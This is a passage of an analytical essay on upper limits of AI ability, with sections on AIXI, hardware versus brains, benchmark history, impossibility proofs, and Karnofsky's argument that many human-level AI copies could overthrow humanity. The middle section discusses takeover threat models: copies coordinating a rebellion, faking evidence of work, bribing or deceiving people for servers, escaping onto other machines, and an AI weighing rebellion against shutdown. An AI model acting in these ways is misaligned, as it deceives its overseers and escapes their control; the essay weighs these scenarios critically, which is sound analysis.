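Here π is the agent, a rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far. *E* contains every environment that a computer program could generate, each with its own rule for giving rewards. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in environment *e*, and is at most 1. *K*(*e*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates *e*, so simpler environments count for more. An environment that takes 10 bits has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. An agent scores high only if it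 does well in many environments without knowing in advance which one it is in.

AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, starts with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and gives simpler ones more weight. It updates the weights with each observation by the ordinary rules of probability, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across all the hypotheses, up to its planning horizon. It has no separate rule for curiosity and explores only when the information is likely to bring more reward later. Its advantage holds only on average, as Genewein and colleagues point out, and a specialist may beat it in any particular environment.

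So the scale has a top, and nothing in its definition puts people there. We can't calculate exactly how far below it we are, because *K*(*e*) is incomputable, since no program can find the shortest program for every environment. Computers can't work out anyone's exact score or AIXI's next move. Algorithms that approximate AIXI improve with more computing time, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of compute for steady gains. A more practical version from 2011 learned noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man, but it was far from superintelligent.

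Another difficulty is that the length of the shortest program depends on the choice of programming language. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount. This is negligible for very long programs, but it can reorder the short ones, which carry most of the weight. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice of language can leave AIXI following one arbitrary routine forever, because it gives too much weight to the hypothesis that any departure will end its rewards. AIXI also can't correctly represent a world that contains AIXI, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not, although recent work has extended the theory to agents that are part of their environment.

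The measure shows only that a coherent idea of general ability need not stop at the human level. Whether any affordable machine will exceed that level depends on hardware and algorithms.

### Digital minds compared with brains

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described three ways a mind could greatly exceed ours. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster, like Vinge's weak superhumanity. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, by roughly the margin that separates people from other animals. Bostrom thought that any one of these could in time develop the other two.

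The case for the first form starts with hardware. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast interview, Legg compared a brain with a large data centre:

| | Human brain | Data centre | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 million watts | 10 million |
| Weight | a few pounds | several million pounds | 1 million |
| Signal frequency | 100 to 200 per second | 10 billion per second | 50 to 100 million |
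| Signal speed | 30 metres per second | 300,000 kilometres per second | 10 million |

The advantages partly trade off against each other, because signals have farther to travel in a larger machine. A signal at 30 metres per second takes five milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light takes one microsecond to cross a 300-metre data centre. So a machine 2,000 times as wide as a brain can still send a signal across itself 5,000 times as fast.

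The table does not show, however, that a machine will think ten million times as fast as a person, because signal frequency is not the speed of thought. A brain's neurons all work at once, whereas a chip has to work through a simulated network piece by piece and fetch the connection strengths from memory. Just storing a network as large as a brain would take a great many chips. Some critics argue that on present hardware such a network would run no faster than a brain, although the same chips could run many copies of it. That limit can't apply to every useful network, since language models already write much faster than people.

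Copying may matter more than speed. Genewein and colleagues emphasise that engineers can copy a program together with everything in its memory. A human expert takes decades to train, and so does the next one. A developer that has trained one digital specialist can start thousands more, pause them when demand falls, restore them from a backup and move them to better computers. Copying is most relevant to Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence, because even a human-level system would exist in large numbers.

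Identical copies of a program can also share what they learn by averaging the changes that learning makes to their internal settings, so each gains from the experience of all of them. People have to compress their experience into speech or writing, which others then have to interpret. Genewein and colleagues caution that a system that only has recordings of another agent's actions may learn which events go together without learning what its own actions would cause.

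They also list advantages of biology. Analogue devices could in principle use less energy than digital ones. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that people benefit from communicating slowly, because taking in and passing on so little information forces us to build compact models of the world and of each other. A machine that can communicate much faster may never need to form such abstractions. Models that learn from human data seem to acquire many of our abstractions, though it isn't clear that this is enough.

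Vinge's example of the speeded-up dog suggests that none of this directly establishes Bostrom's third form of superintelligence, quality. The best reason to expect gains in quality is that more memory and computing time let a system consider possibilities that a person has to leave out, as chess programs already do to win.

### The limits that remain

Some physical limits on computing are so remote that they rule out very little. Bremermann's limit allows a kilogram of matter to process about 10⁵⁰ bits per second, and the Bekenstein bound allows something the size of a brain to contain about 10⁴² bits. Landauer's principle is more informative. It gives the least energy that a device must spend to erase one bit of information, which at room temperature is

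$$E_{\min}=k_{B}T\ln 2\approx(1.38\times10^{-23})(300)(0.693)\approx2.9\times10^{-21}\ \text{joules}.$$

A brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second at the minimum energy per erasure. The neuron models that Shulman and Bostrom cite, at 1,000 to 1.2 million operations per second for each of 10¹¹ neurons, imply that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that matching what a brain can do would likely take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. At the top of that range, the brain's energy would be enough for about 70,000 erasures per operation, and at the bottom, about 700 million.

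But a single operation can erase many bits. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers and keeps only the sum erases about 32 bits, and an ordinary chip erases many more in the intermediate steps. If each operation erased 10,000 bits, the gap between the brain and the physical limit would be a factor of only seven on the highest estimate and 70,000 on the lowest.

The comparison makes it likely that physics allows a device with a brain's power supply to compute more than a brain, but it doesn't prove that anyone can build one. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that AI developers use heavily, does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second on 700 watts. If the brain also does 10¹⁵, it is 35 times as efficient as the chip. AI developers make up for this by using far more electricity, as Legg's 200 million watts illustrate. The calculation also doesn't show that more operations would bring more intelligence,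 because that depends on having suitable algorithms. And if neurons do much more than in the simple models, there is less room for improvement.

Some of the limits that Genewein and colleagues describe would affect a superintelligence much sooner. Unless it could simulate an organism or an economy accurately enough, it would have to wait for real-world experiments. It would need time, energy and materials to build things. The finite precision of its measurements would limit how far ahead it could predict something like the weather.

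Mathematics also sets limits. To find the shortest round trip through 20 cities by checking every route, a computer has to compare about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, and adding five cities multiplies that number by about five million. Faster computers can't keep up with that growth for long. But cleverer methods avoid checking every route, and in 2006 mathematicians proved which route was shortest for a problem with 85,900 stops. A limit on the worst case can therefore be a poor guide to the cases that people care about. This is also why Genewein and colleagues think we can't tell from the known limits whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing.

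### How wide is the human range?

If human ability were a natural stopping point, progress should slow as machines approach the level of the best people. Bostrom and other writers who expect rapid change often argue instead that machines will quickly cross the range from a dull person to a genius, because that range is small on the scale of possible minds. The records for chess, Go and image recognition are long enough to test both ideas.

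In 1967 Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, played chess in human tournaments at the level of a modest club player. It also beat Hubert Dreyfus. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Chess programs kept improving, and by 2020 the best were rated more than 500 points above the highest rating any person had reached. A 400-point lead corresponds to expected odds of about ten to one. The comparison with human ratings is rough, because the programs mostly earn their ratings against each other.

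The first Go programs that could beat a beginner appeared in the late 1960s. By 2012 the program Zen had reached the level of a strong amateur and could defeat a leading professional if it started with a four-stone advantage. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. In October 2017 DeepMind reported that a newer version, which had learned without any human games, had beaten the 2016 version by 100 games to none. Go programs took almost fifty years to get from beginner to champion level, but only four of those years to get from strong amateur to champion, and nineteen months later they were far stronger than the champion.

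Image recognition progressed even faster. In the ImageNet competition, a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and may make five guesses per photograph. One person who had practised the task got 5.1% wrong, and another with less practice got about 12% wrong. The best programs matched the less practised person in 2013 and beat the more practised one in 2015.

Human level did not hold up progress in any of these cases. The article in Skeptic says that machines often become superhuman soon after they match people, and this happened in Go and image recognition. The evidence is weaker for the claim that the human range is narrow. Measured by the years machines took to cross it, the range was wide in chess and narrow in image recognition, and in Go its width depends on whether one starts from a beginner or a strong amateur. Years are also a poor measure because they depend on how much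 effort people put in. A few enthusiasts wrote the early Go programs, whereas AlphaGo had Google's money and computers.

All three tasks also have clear scores and plenty of examples to learn from, which makes them unusually easy to improve at. Success at them is weaker evidence about running a company or choosing a research problem. Even on these tasks, a program that beats people on average can still do worse than them in some cases. In 2019 researchers photographed household objects from odd angles and in unexpected places, and leading image programs scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet. In 2023 an amateur Go player, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a top program by using a weakness that another program had discovered. In centuries of professional-level play, nobody had found a comparable weakness in the best human players.

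### From caution to confidence

In January 2017, researchers meeting at Asilomar, California, drew up 23 principles for AI development. One of them, Capability Caution, states that since there is no consensus, people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". For *How Smart Can AI Get?*, Conn (2017) asked researchers about this principle. They broadly agreed with it, but for different reasons. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville compared it with cryptography, where designers plan for the worst case. Guruduth Banavar of IBM worried that assuming a limit would restrict the benefits of AI. Dan Weld of the University of Washington accepted the principle as a scientist, but disliked what he saw as a hint that superhuman AI was imminent. He was more concerned about job losses and terrorists misusing AI.

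The principle is weaker than it may sound, because it also counts against assuming that there is no limit. Conn explains it as meaning that, until we know better, it is safer to assume that no upper limits exist. That assumption can be sensible when planning precautions, if underestimating a system would do more harm than overestimating it, but it would need separate evidence as a forecast.

Legg was willing to make the forecast in a December 2025 interview for the Google DeepMind podcast. Asked whether human intelligence would be the upper limit of what is possible, he answered "absolutely not". Besides citing the hardware figures, he pointed out that cranes lift more than people can and that the Hubble telescope sees further, and he expected machines to surpass people in reasoning too. The comparison makes it harder to believe that human ability is special, but a crane is superhuman at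 only one thing, and engineers understood levers long before they built cranes. Legg himself made his prediction depend on a growing understanding of how to build intelligent systems. He also allowed that a superintelligence might be little better than people at some things, perhaps because the problems are too hard for any computer.

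## The argument that many human-level systems would already be dangerous, 2021 to 2023

Good's proviso about docility concerned ultraintelligent machines, and Vinge thought that even a human-like mind would be dangerous if it ran fast enough. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems with ordinary human ability would be dangerous if there were enough copies of them. He claimed that the copies could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of humanity.

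Karnofsky left aside whether AI would ever want to overthrow humanity. He supposed that people keep building systems that can plan and do research about as well as we can, and that these systems cooperate to overthrow us, and he asked who would win. Bostrom had imagined a machine with "cognitive superpowers", such as hacking computers all over the world or inventing weapons that no army could resist. Karnofsky's systems need only match a person at any work that can be done remotely from a computer.

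The advantage of human-level systems would be their numbers. Training a large system takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system already has the hardware to run a great many copies. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and do research that makes each copy cheaper to run. Karnofsky thought there might soon be billions of them. He compared them to a population of skilled people on another planet, as large as ours and growing fast, who want to bring down our civilisation and can act only through the internet.

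### How many copies?

The size of this population is the easiest part of the argument to check. Karnofsky assumed that it takes 10³⁰ operations to train the first human-level system and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run one copy. If the developer then spends as much computation on running copies as it spent on training, it gets

$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{operations}}{10^{14}\ \text{operations per second}}=10^{16}\ \text{seconds}\approx 320\ \text{million years}$$

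of work. That could be 320 million copies working for a year each, which is more than a thousand times the workforce of Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

Published estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At the same compute per copy, that is enough to run about 160,000 copies for a year, roughly the workforce of one large company. If the training took a hundred days, the same chips could run about 580,000 copies at once. A run of 10³⁰ operations may not be far off. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* that by 2030 American power supplies could support runs of between 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³⁰ operations, and chip production could support runs of about 9 × 10²⁹.

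The running cost is even less certain than the training cost. Carlsmith's range for matching a brain was 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, which gives these numbers of copy-years:

| Operations per second for one copy | Training run of 5 × 10²⁶ | Training run of 10³⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1.6 million | 3.2 billion |
| 10¹⁴ | 160,000 | 320 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 16,000 | 32 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 160 | 320,000 |

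Replacing the 2025 training estimate with Karnofsky's multiplies the number of copies by 2,000. Moving from one end of Carlsmith's range to the other changes it by a factor of 10,000, so the number depends most on how much compute each copy needs to run. Stewart Hunter and Taylor (2024) conclude in *Counting AGIs* that if human-level systems need a lot of compute to run, the world would be almost unchanged just after they arrive.

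The two inputs are also connected. Developers use most training computation to run the system on examples and correct it. Dividing the training computation by the computation needed to run one copy for a year therefore gives roughly the number of years of experience the system needs to learn. Karnofsky gets hundreds of millions of copy-years because his system needs hundreds of millions of years of practice. If someone invented a method that learned as quickly as a person does, from about thirty years of experience, the computation used for training would afterwards be enough for only about thirty copy-years.

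However, the developer of such a system would probably own far more hardware than it had used for training, and that total limits the number of copies. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimated that OpenAI could already run tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. Fewer copies can also do the same amount of work if they run faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected a leading company to be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at fifty times human speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. Even if those copies were no more intelligent than people, they would do as much thinking in a day as fifty million people.

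### Cotra's biological anchors

Karnofsky based his inputs on his colleague Ajeya Cotra's report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra tried to predict when developers could afford to train transformative AI by comparing estimates of how much computation they would need and how much they would have each year.

Nobody knew how much computation training would need, so Cotra used quantities from biology as rough guides, or anchors. The most important was the human brain. Suppose the system has to do about as many operations per second as a brain. The computation needed for training is then that number multiplied by the number of examples the system has to learn from and by the length of each example in seconds. If an example takes a second, as when a system predicts the next few words, training needs comparatively little computation. If it takes a day, because the system learns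 only at the end of the day whether it has done well, training needs 86,400 times as much. Cotra considered lengths from seconds to years. Another anchor was the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution, a quantity much like the one Shulman and Bostrom had estimated. The weighted average of all the anchors pointed to the early 2050s.

Karnofsky chose values that fit an earlier arrival, around 2036. He assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the compute he gives as the report's central estimate, which allows more copies, but that training takes relatively little compute, which leads to fewer. He says the central values would give an even larger population.

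In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander finds that Cotra was about right on how fast spending would grow and chip prices would fall, but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200% a year, according to Epoch AI's data. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold that she and a later modeller, Tom Davidson, had expected. Over five years, that compounds to growth of about 140,000-fold instead of about 600-fold.

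Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it seemed a harder target, and she wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Marius Hobbhahn challenged the assumption in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, where his best guess was a halving every 1.3 to 1.6 years instead of her 2 to 3.5. By 2022 Cotra had moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040. John Crox later put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version of the model and got 2030.

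Researchers also revised her estimate of how much data a system needs. She had assumed that the number of training examples grows as the 0.8th power of a network's size. As she noted in her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla result showed that it should instead grow in direct proportion. A network a thousand times larger then needs a thousand times as many examples, not about 250 times as many. Training therefore takes more compute relative to running the system, so the compute used for training could run more copies of it.

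The errors in the forecast don't refute Karnofsky's argument, but if human-level AI arrives earlier, there will be less hardware to run it on and fewer copies at the start. Growing from 160,000 copies to 320 million is a 2,000-fold increase. At a tenfold increase each year, that would take a little over three years, or longer if running costs fell more slowly than training costs have.

### Would the copies win?

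A lone human-level system might decide not to attempt a takeover. Many people have wanted to rule the world and none has succeeded. *How dangerous is human-level AI?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers which of the reasons they failed would also apply to a machine. Its example is an AI that cares only about making paperclips. If the AI can make 100,000 before its engineers shut it down, it may prefer that to a rebellion that would probably fail. But if ruling the world would bring a billion paperclips, a 1-in-10,000 chance of success has the same expected value as a certain 100,000. The chance of failure would therefore deter a system that dislikes risk or has modest goals, but it might not deter one that maximises its expected total.

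The system might also try and fail. A commenter on the essay imagines that a system seeking power must get past a thousand obstacles, each with a 1% chance of stopping it. The chance of getting past all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If 160,000 copies each made an independent attempt, at least one would almost certainly succeed. But copies of the same program would tend to fail at the same obstacles, and the first failures would alert people to the other attempts. A human-level system that killed everyone would also have to keep the power stations running and replace its own broken disks.

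Karnofsky assumes that the copies avoid this by waiting until they can act together, as most rebels do before a revolution. Another commenter on the essay thinks loyal copies would have an advantage over human organisations, because a robot army wouldn't rebel and a robot company's staff wouldn't leave for a rival. But copies aren't necessarily loyal to each other. If each one wants only the highest score on its own task, it has a reason to inform on the rest.

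The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that an AI system pursuing goals over years would be up against people who use AI themselves, for tasks whose results people can check once the work is done, such as writing secure software. They accept that such systems may exist, and that AI may come to far surpass today's people in many fields. But they doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

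Barak and Edelman's reason is that intelligence helps less the further ahead one has to plan. A sophisticated weather model beats a simple one over a few days, but eventually neither beats the seasonal average. They think companies and countries become unpredictable in a similar way. They also cite Swedish army entrance tests. Men who became chief executives of large firms scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and future doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. They argue that if cognitive skill were the key to leadership, executives would come from the top 0.1%. But the figures cover only the human range, so they are weak evidence about a mind well outside it.

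Karnofsky's argument doesn't require AI systems to be better strategists than people, since his copies plan about as well as people do and outnumber them. The more serious challenge is that people's own AI systems might offset the attackers' numerical advantage. He replies that a balance of power among companies and governments gives no protection if the AI systems on every side would rather cooperate with each other than with us. Barak and Edelman see no reason to expect that of systems trained on short tasks, because such training would consistently produce a long-term goal only if the goal were connected to success at those tasks. They concede that training might produce long-term goals by accident, but they think preventing this is easier than giving a long-term planner the right goals. The dispute therefore depends largely on what AI systems would want, a question Karnofsky had set aside.

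The copies would also need to run on chips that someone owns. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, enough in principle to run ten copies by Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power each needs. So 160,000 copies would need 16,000 chips and about 11 megawatts, which a well-funded company could rent. But 320 million copies would need 32 million chips and about 22 gigawatts, the output of about twenty large nuclear reactors. Karnofsky suggests that AI could keep a huge population in a fairly small space, perhaps underground. That is plausible for 160,000 copies, but 320 million would require far more efficient chips.

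His other suggestions are harder to dismiss. The copies could stay in the data centres that people built for them and fake evidence of their work so that the owners keep paying for electricity. They could also bribe, deceive or threaten people into renting servers for them. If people noticed in time, they could still stop the copies from multiplying. A commenter on Cotra's update points out that chip factories cost billions of dollars and governments can easily control them.

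Karnofsky thinks even keeping human-level AI scarce would be risky, because most of the world's computers would then be available to the first system that escaped. The researcher Carl Shulman calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The danger would then depend on whether any one system could find enough security holes to copy itself onto other machines.

### Particular abilities as the threshold

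Sarma and colleagues warned that dangerous abilities may arrive before AGI. A system might, for example, be able to break into other computers long before it could do most ordinary jobs. "Human level" may therefore be the wrong threshold to watch, and a weakness in an AI system is reassuring only if the system would need the missing skill to do harm. Lacking emotions or a sense of humor, for example, would not make a system safer if it could take over a power grid without them.

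AI research is a similar case. If AI does 90% of the work almost instantly and people do the other 10%, research goes ten times as fast. If AI does 99%, it goes a hundred times as fast. Research could therefore speed up greatly before AI can replace even one researcher.

"Human level" is still a useful approximation when systems are far from it, because general-purpose models have tended to improve at many things at once. It becomes less useful as systems get closer, when the order in which they gain skills starts to matter. Uneven abilities can also make a system less dangerous. A system would need many skills together to take over the world and stay in control, so one that is superhuman at hacking but loses track of its plans after a day could do enormous damage without being able to hold on to power.

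If human-level copies are enough for a catastrophe, a ceiling at human level would limit the danger without removing it. People could still understand what the AI systems were doing and would have some chance of catching their mistakes. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* gives reasons to expect the risk to rise steeply above that level, including that good security engineers find holes that average ones miss. Based on the 2025 training estimate and Karnofsky's running cost, human-level copies would probably need years of growth and a lot of luck before they could threaten everyone. More capable systems could do it with fewer copies and in less time, so people would have less chance to notice and respond.

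## Arguments that machines learning from data cannot reach human level, 2022 to 2026

Karnofsky's argument assumes that someone can build a machine that does whatever a person can do at a computer. Several researchers deny that this is possible, and some claim to have proved that it is impossible. Dreyfus's objection to handwritten rules doesn't apply to a machine that learns, so these researchers argue that learning from data has limits of its own.

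People also learn from what they have seen, so an argument against human-level machines is doubtful if it would rule out people too. Impossibility proofs often cover only the hardest cases anyone can construct, which may never come up in real work. A machine can also do a person's job without working the way a human mind does, so it could still be possible to build one even if nobody can copy a human mind.

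### Ergodicity and past data

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith made the most sweeping of these arguments in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025), which holds that AGI is mathematically impossible. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. A person is a complex system, by which they mean one that evolves, never settles into equilibrium and behaves differently in different contexts. They argue that mathematics can model such systems only in part, so no program can reproduce what a person does. They defend the argument against critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026).

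The formal core of the argument is the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one very long run equals the average over all possible runs:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\int_{0}^{T}X(t)\,dt=E[X]$$

*X*(*t*) is the quantity we are measuring at time *t*, and *E*[*X*] is its average across all possible runs. Rolling a die is ergodic because one person who rolls it 6,000 times gets about the same average as 6,000 people who roll it once each.

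Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as he loses, and one win and one loss multiply his wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about $13,000, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for nearly all of the average.

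A learning program searches for the settings that give the smallest average error on past examples. According to statistical theory, it will also do well on new examples if they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so some situations in which a program is used will always differ from those its training data covered, and a low training error doesn't guarantee that it will do well in the future.

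This argument moves too quickly from non-ergodicity to unpredictability. Suppose someone picks one of two trick coins, one with two heads and the other with two tails, and tosses it for ever. The process is non-ergodic, because every run is all heads or all tails while the average across runs is half heads. Yet after one toss we can predict all the others. The gamble is learnable too, since a program could work out both factors and their probabilities from a few thousand rounds and advise people not to play. Landgrebe and Smith respond that this simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns. But then the argument depends on the claim about patterns, and ergodicity adds little to it. Human life also has plenty of recurrent patterns, such as yearly tax returns, most of which resemble the previous year's.

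A system can also succeed without a guarantee that it will. A doctor who trained twenty years ago has no guarantee that her training fits the next patient, but she usually copes. Landgrebe and Smith accept that people can do this. They write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. They also think the brain is purely physical. So at least one physical system copes with an open-ended world, and evolution produced it without a mathematical model of anything. Landgrebe and Smith doubt that engineers can do the same, because they think neither explicit equations nor the huge implicit models produced by training can capture a complex system as a whole. Their argument includes no figure for how much of such a system an implicit model can capture, so people have to find out by building one.

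Their answer to the argument from physics is stronger. They note that it rests on a conjecture, Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, and that using the principle would require the equations and exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure all that. This seems right as an objection to copying a particular brain particle by particle, but the argument from physics was only meant to establish that a suitable program exists.

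They also object that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system, and so would not predict an open environment. But an exact simulation of a human accountant could still do the accounts, because the accountant herself is only one path of such a system and does them without being able to predict the economy.

Universal approximation theorems, the best known of them from 1989, state that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as we like. Some people infer that a network can represent intelligent behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith reply, correctly, that the theorems don't show whether training will find the right settings, and that they assume a fixed function over a fixed range. The theorems do answer the objection that networks are too simple to represent what people do.

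### A theorem about learning human behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that no one can find a program with human-like behaviour in a realistic amount of time by learning from data. They accept that such a program exists and that thinking may be a form of computation.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes of human situations and the behaviour that goes with them, without errors or bias, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. Each situation *s* is a string of *n* binary digits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation *s*. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed limit *K*, such that

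$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_n}\left[A(s)\in B_s\right]\ \geq\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n).$$

The fraction on the right is the chance that a random choice of behaviour would pass as human. If 1% of the possible behaviours would pass, Ingenia's program needs to do only slightly better than 1%. The margin ε may shrink as situations become more complex, though no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of *n*. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, and her probability of success may shrink within the same limit. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

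The proof links it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here someone gets strings of binary digits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. This sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. That means that no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem. (Results like this rest on conjectures such as P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe and nobody has proved.)

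Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. She treats the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and runs her method on them.
2. She tests the resulting program on fresh examples, repeats the whole process several times and keeps the best program.
3. If that program clearly beats chance, a perfect predictor must exist. If it doesn't, she concludes that none does.

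Her method would then quickly solve a problem that can't be solved quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the method can't exist, and that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human until someone tests it rigorously.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the error in the first step. Ingenia's method has to work on examples of human behaviour, but the strings and labels in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any source, and the proof does not show that human behaviour is like them. A method might learn human behaviour and fail on these other data. Requiring the method to work on both makes the theorem true, but it then amounts to the result, known to computer scientists since the 1980s, that no method can learn every function that a fast program can compute.

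Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels of ImageNet photographs". No step of the mathematics changes, so the proof would also show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, though programs learned to do it more than a decade ago. It would even show that learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than average is intractable.

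Van Rooij and colleagues set such a low bar that ordinary chatbots are evidence against their reading of the theorem. Nearly every string of words is nonsense, so a language model that finishes a sentence sensibly does far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that success in simple situations doesn't carry over to complex ones, and that however much AI improves, it will be wrong in exponentially many situations. But an AI could be wrong in that many situations and still be right in nearly all of them. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible strings of 1,000 binary digits, and a program that failed on one in a billion of them would still fail on about 10²⁹².

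The proof is therefore about the worst case, which has no known connection to human behaviour and, as in route-finding, may be far harder than the cases that matter. One could try to repair the proof by finding some human behaviour that is as hard to learn. For example, people with pen and paper can compute a cryptographic function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can learn the rule from inputs and outputs alone. Guerzhoy replies that the learning may become easy if the data include the intermediate steps or the function's code. If the data leave these out, the task becomes artificial, since a human apprentice would fail at it too and an employer who wants the function computed can run the code.

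The theorem covers every learning method, so if it applied to human behaviour, it would also cover a child who learns to talk and act by watching adults. A defender can reply that evolution has given the child a brain suited to the task, but engineers also build programs with structures suited to their tasks. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet had a structure suited to pictures, in which the same small detector scans every part of the image. Nobody knows whether developers will find a structure that works as well for human behaviour in general, but no proof rules it out.

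Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that if producing a human-level speaker is intractable for any physical process, then it was intractable for evolution. Anyone who accepts that intractability claim must hold either that P = NP or that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. The second option isn't absurd, given the selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom described, but it is a lot to assume. The objection doesn't quite apply to van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution only had to produce creatures that survived, and human behaviour is whatever resulted. It never had to match an existing pattern of behaviour. That difference also limits what their theorem could prove, even if someone repaired it. They treat "human-like or human-level" cognition as one target, but a developer who wants good software or a correct diagnosis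 doesn't have to reproduce the distribution of human answers, which includes the wrong ones.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-level AI is feasible. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has shown it to be inevitable, and this point doesn't depend on their theorem.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, have a proof that works, for a much narrower conclusion. They consider AI systems that may answer a question or abstain, and they define three properties:

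- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer.
- People *trust* it if they assume that it is accurate.
- It has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person can solve a problem and prove the solution correct, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

No system can have all three. Suppose a system *A* checks whether computer programs eventually stop, and a program *G* runs *A* on *G* itself. If *A* returns "stops", *G* runs for ever. If *A* returns anything else, including no verdict, *G* stops at once. An accurate *A* can't return "stops", because *G* would then run for ever. It can't return "runs for ever" either, because *G* would then stop. So *A* gives no verdict, and *G* stops. Anyone who trusts *A* to be accurate can use this reasoning to prove that *G* stops, a result that *A* itself can never return.

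This argument resembles Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem, but it doesn't require people to know that a machine is consistent. Panigrahy and Sharan include the assumption of consistency in their definition of trust, and they don't claim that people reason better than machines in general. If the people who trust *A* are wrong about it, their proof fails.

*A*'s developers could train a new version to recognise *G*, but someone could then write a new *G* that consults the new version. The problem also arises over a finite number of steps. For any number *T*, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that doesn't stop within *T* steps. A person who trusts *A* can prove this in a few lines, but *A* has to abstain unless it runs for at least about *T* steps itself, and *T* could be a trillion.

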